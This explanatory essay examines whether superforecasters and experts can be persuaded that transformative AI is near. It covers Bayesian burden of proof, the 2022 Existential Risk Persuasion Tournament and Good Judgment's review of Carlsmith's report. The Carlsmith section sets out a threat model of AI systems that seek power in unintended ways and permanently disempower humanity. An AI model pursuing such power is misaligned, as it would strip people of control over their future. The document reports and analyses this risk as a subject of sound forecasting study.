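# Can forecasters be persuaded that transformative AI is near, and how much proof should the claim need?

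## What it means to persuade a forecaster, and what a burden of proof is

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Informed people disagree about whether it will come, and their estimates of when differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with similar training, in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and RAND staff checked it.

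Since 2022 researchers have tested whether argument can narrow that gap. They use much the same method each time, asking a person for a probability or a date, presenting arguments, new evidence or an opponent to argue with, and then asking again. The difference between the two answers is the update, and in this literature a forecaster has been persuaded if the update is in the direction of the argument. A large tournament in 2022 produced very little persuasion.

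A result like that could mean that stubborn people ignored good evidence, or that sensible people gave weak evidence the small weight it deserved. Choosing between these readings requires some view of how much evidence the claim needs, which is its burden of proof.

### Who the forecasters are

Most of the experiments compare domain experts with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. The name comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events in the near future (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues 2014) credits the win to training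 against cognitive biases, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, better formulas for combining forecasts, and moving the best individuals into elite teams.

That last practice could mistake luck for skill. Whoever tops a league table has usually had some luck, so the leaders of one year should slip back towards the average in the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the chosen forecasters instead stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics, and the case for listening to them rests on this record.

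The record is weak evidence here because it covers only questions that resolved, meaning that the answer became known and the forecast could be scored. No one has a scored record on TAI. Sarma and colleagues accept that pooled forecasts from skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions, but warn that short-range accuracy does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

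Domain experts are worth hearing because they know the subject. A person who builds AI systems knows which obstacles have recently been overcome and which have not. But experts also lack a record on this question, and people who believe in a field's prospects may be more likely to enter it. It is also somewhat unclear which expertise is relevant, since training a neural network and estimating the date of an economic upheaval are different skills. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive (Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*).

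### Arrival, transformation and catastrophe

"AI is going to be a very big deal soon" can mean at least three things, and a forecaster may accept one while rejecting the others.

The claim about timing is that AI systems with a given level of ability will exist by some date. The usual threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though the exact threshold varies by study. The claim about transformation is that such systems will remake the economy. The claim about catastrophe is that they may do terrible harm, in the worst case an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

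Timing and transformation are separate questions because an invention takes time to spread. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability from its operational deployment, and both from the start of measurable effects on society. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector trailed adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the historical lag may not apply to AI. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The term TAI adds to the confusion because it is defined by effects rather than abilities, so a question about when TAI will arrive is about both timing and transformation.

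Karnofsky stated his claims separately, which makes them easier to argue with. He put the chance of AI able to automate scientific and technological progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If such AI arrived, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon afterwards stop being the main force in world events. Together, these estimates imply at least a one-in-three chance of that happening this century. His scenarios include a world run by "digital people" as well as one run by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend), so the combined estimate is not a forecast of catastrophe.

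This separation matters when interpreting experiments. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by some date and thinks catastrophe is 2% likely if it arrives. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, her probability of catastrophe is 1%. If she is then persuaded that AGI is 80% likely, that probability rises to only 1.6%. A study that asked only about catastrophe would record almost no change, even though she had changed her mind a good deal about timing. The risk of catastrophe also doesn't depend entirely on AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of AGI could pose significant risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological research.

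### How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the line "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979, when writing about claims such as levitation and alien visitors. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the idea back to Enlightenment arguments over miracles and complains that Sagan never said what "extraordinary" meant.

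The most influential of those arguments comes from the philosopher David Hume. In *Of Miracles* (1748), he held that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". When a witness reports that a dead man was restored to life, Hume compares how improbable it is that the witness is deceiving or mistaken with how improbable it is that the event happened, and rejects whichever is the greater miracle. Early in the next century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace drew the general conclusion that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proofs it needs. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1902) also gave a way to work out how strong, using a form of what is now Bayes' rule to reason from an observed event back to its possible causes.

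The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The prior is the probability before the evidence comes in. Then:

*odds after the evidence = prior odds × Bayes factor*

*Bayes factor = (chance of this evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of this evidence if the claim is false)*

One of Laplace's examples was an urn with a million balls, only one of them white. Someone draws a ball, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that it was white. He would report white with probability 0.9 if the ball was white and 0.1 if it was black, so the Bayes factor is 9. Prior odds of 1 to 999,999 become 9 to 999,999, or about 1 in 111,000. The report is evidence for the claim, but the prior odds were so low that the claim is still very unlikely.

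The mathematician Condorcet recorded an objection to this in the eighteenth century. Suppose a trustworthy man says ticket 256 won a lottery of 100,000 tickets. Everyone believes him, although the odds against that ticket were 99,999 to 1. Why is his word enough here but not in the urn example?

The answer lies in the denominator of the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Suppose this man also tells the truth nine times in ten. If ticket 256 did not win, he must have said something false (one chance in ten) and then picked 256 out of 99,999 wrong numbers. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.9 divided by 0.1/99,999, or about 900,000, and the final odds are 9 to 1 that he is right. Strong evidence need not look dramatic, but it must be something we would hardly ever see if the claim were false.

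The burden of proof for a claim is the Bayes factor needed to raise its probability from the prior to the value its proponents assert.

| Prior | Factor to reach 10% | Factor to reach 50% | Factor to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19 | 171 |
| 20% | already above | 4 | 36 |

Raising a forecaster's probability that TAI is near from 1% to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if TAI is near as if it is not. Raising it from 20% to 50% takes evidence that is only 4 times as likely. If two forecasters both judge the evidence ten times as likely if TAI is near, the one who began at 1% ends at about 9% and the one who began at 20% ends at about 71%, though neither has ignored anything. The dispute over near-term TAI is therefore largely about the prior, the probability a forecaster holds before seeing the evidence. The burden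 of proof also depends on how strong the claim is, since "at least 10%" takes much less evidence to establish than "probably".

The same arithmetic helps compare small updates. A forecaster who moves from 1% to 2% has roughly doubled the odds, while one who moves from 50% to 51% has multiplied them by only 1.04, though both have moved one percentage point. Bayes factors for separate pieces of evidence can simply be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent both when the claim is assumed true and when it is assumed false. Five arguments that all rely on the same projection of computing power therefore can't be counted as five separate factors.

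We still need to decide whether near-term TAI is an extraordinary claim. Deming would call a claim extraordinary only if a massive amount of existing evidence contradicts it, so novelty alone does not qualify. In a chapter also called *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, McMahon similarly defends the maxim for claims known to be highly improbable or contrary to well-established science, but rejects it as a general demand. By that standard, TAI looks fairly ordinary, since no established scientific law forbids it.

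Hume himself is less lenient. He discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly" in wanting very strong testimony, because frost did not conform to his experience, though it did not contradict it either. TAI is similar. Experience doesn't rule it out but includes nothing that closely resembles it, which justifies a low prior, though not one as low as a miracle's. The prince was still wrong about frost, so a reasonable demand for evidence can lead someone to reject a true claim.

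### Arguments, observations and where priors come from

More travellers with better stories might have swayed the prince a little, but seeing a frozen river would have convinced him at once, because he would almost never see one if the reports were false.

Clever advocates can build a good case for a false claim as well as for a true one. When a forecaster reads a well-argued essay on AI, the existence of a good case is therefore only weak evidence for the claim, with a Bayes factor not far above 1. The argument can still move a reasonable person by pointing to a fact she had overlooked or by showing that her prior came from a bad comparison. Real people, unlike a perfect reasoner, have not worked out everything that follows from what they already know, and the persuasion experiments partly measure how much they had left to work out.

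Observations work differently, but they too should change minds only where the two sides predicted different things. If the believer and the sceptic both predicted that next year's models would score higher on some test, higher scores should not change either person's view. Crowd forecasts do appear to respond to events. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets have often shifted quickly to earlier AGI dates after major model releases, but a market price cannot show whether they shifted by the right amount.

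The prior usually comes from the outside view, forecasters' term for reasoning from past frequencies. A forecaster picks a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the present one, and counts how often the outcome occurred. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who announces that her company will be the next Google. There may be millions of start-ups, and almost none become Google, so she starts with a tiny probability and has to explain what makes her company different. Her explanation would be an inside view, which is reasoning from the details of the case.

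Laplace compared a count of past cases with knowledge of the mechanism in his treatment of the sunrise. For an event that has happened *n* times without fail, he put the chance that it happens again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming one knows nothing else. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, he got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

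Solar mechanics was well tested, however, and nobody has a theory of AI progress that is equally well tested. An inside view of TAI tends to be a chain of inferences, from trends in computing power to the abilities of future systems, and from those abilities to their economic effects. Each inference is only probable. Laplace also warned that the chance of error in such a chain grows with the number of steps, until it exceeds the chance of truth.

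Another difficulty with the outside view is that someone must choose the reference class. Deming makes this point against Laplace's urns, arguing that in the empirical sciences nobody knows what balls the urn contains. The prior for TAI this century is minute if we treat this century as one candidate among all those in human history for the most important event ever, but much higher if we treat TAI as the goal of a research programme only some seventy years old. Researchers have tried to calculate this second prior.

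## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers put superforecasters and domain experts on teams together, offered money for persuasive arguments, and tracked everyone's forecasts over time. Most of the questions were about disasters caused by AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, but a few asked when advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar writes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that this was the first time superforecasters had been rewarded for accuracy in forecasting AI's arrival.

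### Who took part, and what they did

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organised the tournament. Ezra Karger, an economist who runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, described the tournament's origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a table of his personal estimates of existential risk. Many people cited it, though it was one man's opinion on several subjects. Karger and Tetlock found no systematic survey of a large group's views on the same risks, so they set out to make one.

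The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures appear to be swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. There were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their numbers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their numbers in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes.

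Everyone had to forecast the main catastrophes for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also got a random selection from 45 other questions and could answer more. The questions about AI's arrival were in this optional set, so their samples are small.

About 500 people had applied, and research assistants decided which of them counted as experts. Karger calls the participants a convenience sample, meaning people who were willing to give four months to the project. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so this probably pushed the expert medians up. The superforecasters who took part may also have been more worried than superforecasters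 in general, since three others told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about the risks.

### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

For questions with answers by 2030, FRI held money in escrow and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, which maximises a forecaster's expected payment when she states the probability she believes.

This doesn't work for questions about 2100, because ten dollars payable in 78 years gives forecasters little incentive, and no one would be left to pay after an extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued shortly before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-range stand-ins for long-range outcomes are hard to find.

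FRI instead used reciprocal scoring. On each long-range question about existential risk, a participant gave three numbers: her own probability, her guess at what the superforecasters would say, and her guess at what the experts would say. She could not see the forecasts she was guessing, and FRI scored her guesses by how close they came to the other group's median. If she thinks the other group is careful and well informed, she should expect its forecast to be roughly what careful reasoning would produce, so she has a reason to do that reasoning herself.

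The method depends on the choice of target group. Someone guessing what a random passer-by thinks about a complicated question might do best by saying 50%. Karger and his colleagues had tested a better target, a panel of superforecasters, in a study of 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions whose answers later became known. A third of the participants gave their opinions unpaid, a third earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned money for matching the superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

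But reciprocal scoring can't reward anyone for knowing something the target group doesn't. Suppose an engineer has good private reasons to put the risk from AI at 20%, and expects the superforecasters to settle on 0.4%. She earns the most by predicting 0.4%, even if she is right and the group is wrong. Her 20% is recorded as her own opinion and earns nothing.

The tournament participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This may be because better forecasters were less worried, but there are other possible explanations. Superforecasters had an advantage at this task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. They were no better than experts at predicting experts' views. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so participants whose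 views were already near the superforecasters' median may have scored well without much insight.

The risk medians that FRI mostly reports are based on participants' own beliefs, for which participants earned nothing under reciprocal scoring. The tournament therefore paid for accurate long-range forecasts only in a loose sense. It mostly gave people with good records or relevant knowledge reasons to think hard, then asked them what they honestly thought.

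### Forecasts of arrival and of growth

"Advanced AI" in the tournament meant a single system that could do four things: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to catch it out, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Another question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about machine intelligence, would affirm by a given date that AGI existed. A third asked whether world output in any year before 2100 would exceed the previous record by more than 15%. Hadshar gives these medians:

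| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI (90% range) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| World growth above 15% in a year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% | 25% |

The figures in the last column are less reliable because few AI experts answered. Nine gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the questions on Bostrom and growth. Each superforecaster figure is based on roughly 30 people.

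Karger was struck by how much the groups agreed about AI capabilities. Their forecasts differed by 14 years on when advanced AI would arrive, and by 12 years on when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers (2038 for the experts, 2050 for the superforecasters). Both groups expected machines to do remarkable things within the lifetimes of people now alive.

Other forecasters at the time expected AGI sooner. When the tournament closed, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2028 for a weaker definition of AGI than the tournament's and 2040 for a stronger one. A few months later Samotsvety, a small team with a strong forecasting record, gave a 31% chance that a system able to pass a demanding Turing test would exist by 2030. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by that date that AGI exists. The definitions differ, but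 probably not by enough to explain the gap, so forecasters with good records evidently don't all expect AGI to arrive late.

The two groups were much further apart on growth. The superforecasters put about a 75% chance on AGI by 2100 but less than 3% on a single year of 15% growth. These answers are compatible because, as Karger points out, society might adopt powerful systems only gradually, under regulation, with no single year standing out. Most of these superforecasters already accepted that something like AGI would probably come this century, but doubted that it would transform the economy. An advocate who spent four months showing them benchmark results would have been arguing for a point they had largely granted.

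### Forecasts of catastrophe

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000. "Experts" means AI experts in the first two rows below and experts from all the tournament's fields in the last two.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
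| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The groups agreed about some risks. Both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Scott Alexander, reviewing the tournament on his blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed that where clear past data existed, as with natural pandemics or global warming, the two groups used it and got similar results. They disagreed about events that had never happened before, as one would expect if the dispute is about priors.

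In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and then estimate the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.38% to 1%. Fully convincing them that AGI would exist by 2070 would therefore have raised their median forecast of extinction by only about 0.6 percentage points.

The extinction medians also depend heavily on how the question is asked. FRI put the extinction question to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then asked the same people again, this time with a list of eight or ten rare events and their known probabilities, such as death by lightning. The median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. In follow-up work, FRI removed the lowest item from the list, and several people chose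 the new lowest number, so they may have meant only "very unlikely".

Nobody has run this test on the tournament's superforecasters or experts, who are presumably more used to thinking in probabilities. Still, the results are a reason to treat the difference between 0.38% and 3% with some caution. Forecasts in the middle of the range, such as 20% or 46% for AGI by 2050, are probably less affected.

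### How far anyone moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed.

The clearest exception was extinction from AI by 2100. In the private first stage, the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell by only about a third, from twelvefold to about eightfold.

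The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. The experts roughly halved their odds of extinction, moving towards the sceptics. After four months of access to people who thought AI dangerous, the typical superforecaster cut theirs by about a quarter, moving away from the experts.

Even the experts' change may not be the result of persuasion. Karger mentions that the news at the time could have reassured them, and that the result is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they are not when people argue on the same team. Some participants also dropped out, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts according to a commenter on FRI's announcement. This makes it hard to be sure whether the experts' median changed because members changed their minds or because some of them left.

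Too few people forecast arrival dates early on to allow an equivalent before-and-after comparison. Hadshar does report how the spread of forecasts within each group changed, measured by standard deviation. For the date of advanced AI, it fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. For the date when Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI experts.

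The superforecasters came to agree more with one another, but the gap between them and the experts remained. They may have pooled useful information or drifted towards their teammates' views, and we can't tell which from the spread alone. We can learn very little from the experts' figures because, in a group of five, one person adopting an extreme forecast can triple the standard deviation.

### The same forecasters, asked differently

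Between November 2022 and February 2023, most participants filled in the follow-up survey, without payment for accuracy and without discussion. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that power a comparably profound transformation. It defined TAI by growth, using the same 15% threshold as the tournament. These were the medians:

| Survey question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
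|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| TAI (growth above 15%) by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

In the tournament, superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. A coherent forecast for 2070 should lie between the two. In the survey, they gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, lower than their tournament figure for 2050. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, early in the survey period, which if anything should have raised their estimate.

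Some of this is reasonable. Bostrom might declare that AGI exists long before machines can cheaply replace all human labour. The samples also differ, since about 30 superforecasters answered the tournament question and 78 answered the survey.

The gap between the last two rows of the table can't be explained that way. Both rows describe the same event, and anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the figure for 2100 should be at least as high. But the AI experts' median was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. The same number of people in each group answered both questions, so at least some of them must have contradicted themselves. Softer wording produced another mismatch. About 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years". Among experts the shares were 36% and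 61%.

Hadshar also describes an indirect forecast. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had built a model that estimates when someone could afford enough computation to train a transformative system. Using superforecasters' forecasts for some inputs, such as the price of computing, the model gives roughly a 35% chance by 2070. Superforecasters never endorsed that figure, which still depends on Cotra's own assumptions about how much computation is necessary. A person could therefore accept modest forecasts about hardware and spending but reject the model's conclusion.

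All this makes the burden of proof hard to state. Raising a claim to 50% takes a Bayes factor of about 25 if the starting point is 3.8%, about 7 if it is 13%, and about 2 if it is 35%. These starting points are for partly different claims, and a claim that requires 15% growth deserves a lower prior than one that requires capable machines. But forecasters who give a higher probability to the shorter of two periods have no settled prior for an argument to change, so some of what looks like stubbornness or persuasion in their forecasts may be noise.

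### What the teams argued about

Each team wrote a summary of its discussion, and Hadshar collected their arguments about timing. One team thought the main difference was between people who projected very recent trends and people who took a longer view. Forecasters with short timelines pointed to the language and image models of the previous year or two. Their opponents replied that the field was about 75 years old and that people had confidently predicted success for most of that time.

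Much of the rest concerned scaling, the idea that larger models with more data and computation would reach AGI without a new theoretical breakthrough. Sceptics said that earlier machine learning methods had also brought rapid gains until they reached their limits. One team observed that an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early phase, so nobody can tell during that phase when growth will slow. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats fast progress as proof of more to come, but it doesn't support a late date for AGI either, because the same early data fit a curve that levels off before AGI and one that levels off long after it.

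Sceptics had more specific obstacles in mind as well:

- Being good at one task is easier than being good at many. The other side's answer was Gato, a DeepMind system that could already perform a range of different tasks.
- The last part of a problem can take most of the work. In driverless cars, one team said, the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the effort.
- Most human behaviour leaves no digital record, so for many tasks there would be no training data.
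- Spending on the largest training runs could not keep growing at its recent rate without exceeding what even the biggest companies could afford.

A few arguments were about the question's resolution criteria. One team doubted that anyone would build a system with exactly the four required abilities, and thought that showing it could play *Montezuma's Revenge* might not be a priority for anyone. Such doubts justify a later resolution date, but they aren't evidence about when AI will be powerful. They may partly explain why the superforecasters' date was as late as 2060.

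Both sides cited outside events. War might halt research or set off an arms race. Regulation, recession, sabotage or some unrelated catastrophe might slow progress, and quantum computing might speed it up. One team raised the possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators would not allow AGI.

Teams also argued about whom to trust. Those with short timelines cited Cotra, who had recently moved her dates earlier, and Metaculus, where the median forecast on one AGI question had moved 15 years earlier within months. Sceptics answered that AI forecasts had often been too optimistic, usually citing the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and that Metaculus might be too. Neither side's appeal should count for much. Cotra and the Metaculus forecasters were looking at many of the same new models, so their forecasts were not independent evidence.

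### Did the participants really argue?

A result of "no persuasion" means little if nobody seriously tried to persuade, and several participants complained that nobody did. The best known is Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, whose account Alexander quotes at length. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He had the impression that a respectable publication on one of the tournament's risks was enough to qualify as an expert. He saw only some of the teams, so his observations may not hold for the rest.

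McCluskey also complained that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, but he would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one clear success was with a man who thought it a great mystery how a machine could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical treatment of cause and effect, and the man came to think the problem might be solvable. This removed one obstacle to persuading him, but McCluskey suspected there were others.

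Participants who commented on FRI's announcement blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another said they had never had a mind-changing conversation in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart, and had wanted to set up calls. A third suggested that strong team identities encouraged people to stick to their views.

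Alexander gave some weight to these complaints but did not think they were reason to dismiss the result. He decided that bad incentives had not distorted the forecasts, since little of the money depended on predicting extinction. He also thought incompetence was unlikely, because both groups handled the easy questions sensibly. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed about equally overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.) He was more sympathetic to the idea that participants did not know the subject well enough. Many of them, possibly including some of the AI experts, had not really encountered the arguments about extinction before, and he doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions.

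The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. But FRI recontacted a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of the more capable GPT-4, and they mostly kept their views. Alexander concluded that the disagreement was real. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he lowered it to between 20% and 25% because of the tournament. Measured in odds, that is a larger change than the typical superforecaster made in four months of taking part. He said he would have moved further, but McCluskey's description of the sceptics' arguments made them sound so familiar and weak.

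Karger accepts part of the criticism. He followed the discussions live and found some of them excellent, while others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one typical exchange, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster dismissed it as a random philosopher's opinion, and they got no further. He regards dropout as a big problem for measuring how views changed, but not for the final medians. He says he would now ask fewer questions, structure the debates, and recruit experts from a well-defined population.

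He disagrees that the tournament was shallow by the standards of its field. He says that no earlier study of these risks had engaged experts and superforecasters as much, and that a critic can always say people should have spent longer on a study. This is a reasonable defence of the forecasts as a record of what the participants believed, but a weaker defence of the persuasion result, because a study that improved on its predecessors may still not have given the arguments a proper hearing. FRI took that possibility seriously enough to bring together 22 people in 2023 to argue only about AI risk.

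## Audiences given one long argument: a report and a lecture

Another group of superforecasters was reviewing a single long argument while the tournament's participants divided their attention among dozens of questions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set out a case for worrying about AI in six premises and put a probability on each. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith was a research analyst, gave a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning team in IARPA's tournament, to have its superforecasters review the report and make their own forecasts on the same premises.

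### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power is useful for almost any goal, so he worries that a system whose goals are slightly wrong would have reason to take it from us.

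In the table, each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The "so far" columns multiply the figures down to that row.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
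| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | | 1% | |

Twenty-one superforecasters first answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. The table shows the medians from a final round in May 2023. Carlsmith's figures date from April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, so the gap between him and the superforecasters during the review was wider than the gap between 5% and 1%.

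The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, and the product of their probabilities for those three is twice his. On the fourth, they were much more confident than he was that people would limit the damage, which brings their product down to 10%, close to his 14%. Nearly all the disagreement about the final answer therefore comes from the last two premises. Combining the superforecasters' first four figures with Carlsmith's last two gives 4%, almost his own answer.

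The last premise, that a future without human control would be a catastrophe, is an odd one to put to forecasters because it depends partly on values. Carlsmith thinks it is largely a matter for philosophy and ethics. In the first round, individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

The 80% on the first premise shows that the superforecasters thought powerful AI was likely to come, but it is little evidence that Carlsmith's report persuaded them. The report says little about timing, and he based his own 65% mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other research at Open Philanthropy. The published forecasts also all date from after the superforecasters had the report to review, so we can't tell how far it changed their minds.

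Good Judgment asked separately about AGI, and the final medians were 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 40% for AGI by 2070 is compatible with the 80% for APS systems by the same date because an APS system needs to excel only at some tasks, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by 2026 superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of an expert panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if so, though its definition of AGI may differ from Good Judgment's. Assuming AGI by 2070, Good Judgment's reviewers gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200, so here too, convincing them about timing would have left most of the disagreement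 about catastrophe unresolved.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but they put the overall probability at 1%. Such a mismatch may be a sign of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, which is breaking an event into many required steps, multiplying their probabilities and getting an answer that is too low.

The multiplication itself is sound. For any three events,

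*P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)*

and the same holds for six. The trouble is in the numbers people put in. Many of us hesitate to call anything 95% likely. Someone who never goes above 80% can't get past 26% for a six-step argument (0.8 multiplied by itself six times), even if each step really deserves 95% and the true answer is 74%. Adding more steps lowers the ceiling further.

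People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance that society is bad at controlling AI. If it is, premises 4 and 5 each have a 60% chance of coming true. If it isn't, each has a 5% chance. Without knowing which is true, we would give each premise a 16% chance, and multiplying the two gives about 2.6%. But the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 would be strong evidence that society is bad at controlling AI, which would raise the chance of premise 5 to 46%. The correct chance of both is therefore 7.4%, nearly three times as high.

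The conclusion might also come true even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone could deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if it didn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith accepts this point, and calls the product of his premises' probabilities a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

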